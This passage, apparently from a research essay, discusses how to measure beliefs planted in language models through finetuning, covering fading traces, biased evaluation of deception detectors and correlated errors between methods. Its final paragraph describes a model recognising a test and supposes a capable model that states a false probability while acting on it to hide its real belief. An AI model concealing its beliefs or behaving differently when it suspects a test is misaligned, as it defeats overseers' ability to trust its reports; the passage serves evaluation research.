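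*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that finetuning on fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, makes the traces left by planting false facts fainter. But these changes also affected how far the models agreed with the false facts, so making a planted belief look more natural may also weaken it.

It is also hard to tell whether a planted belief has taken hold. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check for a planted belief with essentially the same techniques they would use to look for a natural one. Keeping only the products for which the model states the planted value favours methods based on stated numbers, and keeping only those for which a probe finds it favours probes. It would be fairer to keep every product and report how each method did under each way of planting.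 Sutradhar and Roger's last step rewarded the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt. They warn that although this raised their main measure of belief, it also made that measure harder to trust.

Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each has a 20% chance of returning a number that is 10 points too high. If their errors are independent, both will do so only 4% of the time. If both depend on a probability that the model writes in its reasoning, they may be wrong together nearly 20% of the time. Stated numbers and choices made after written reasoning share this weakness. Probes and recalibration can also be wrong together if researchers fit both to outcomes. A planted-credence test could measure how much two methods' errors overlap by checking whether they go wrong on the same products and the same copies of the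 model.

The hardest case is a model that recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader's stated preferences and a user's as a test, and writing the code the user would want. They planted beliefs through training partly to avoid this, but they warn that a more capable model might notice the planting and hide how it would otherwise behave. Such a model could state a 30% chance that a pump will fail while believing the chance is 70%, and order spares as if it believed 30%. The tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* can't catch this either, because the model's orders agree with its stated probability. Researchers could try to plant the belief that no test is taking place, but they would need a reliable way to tell whether the model believed it.
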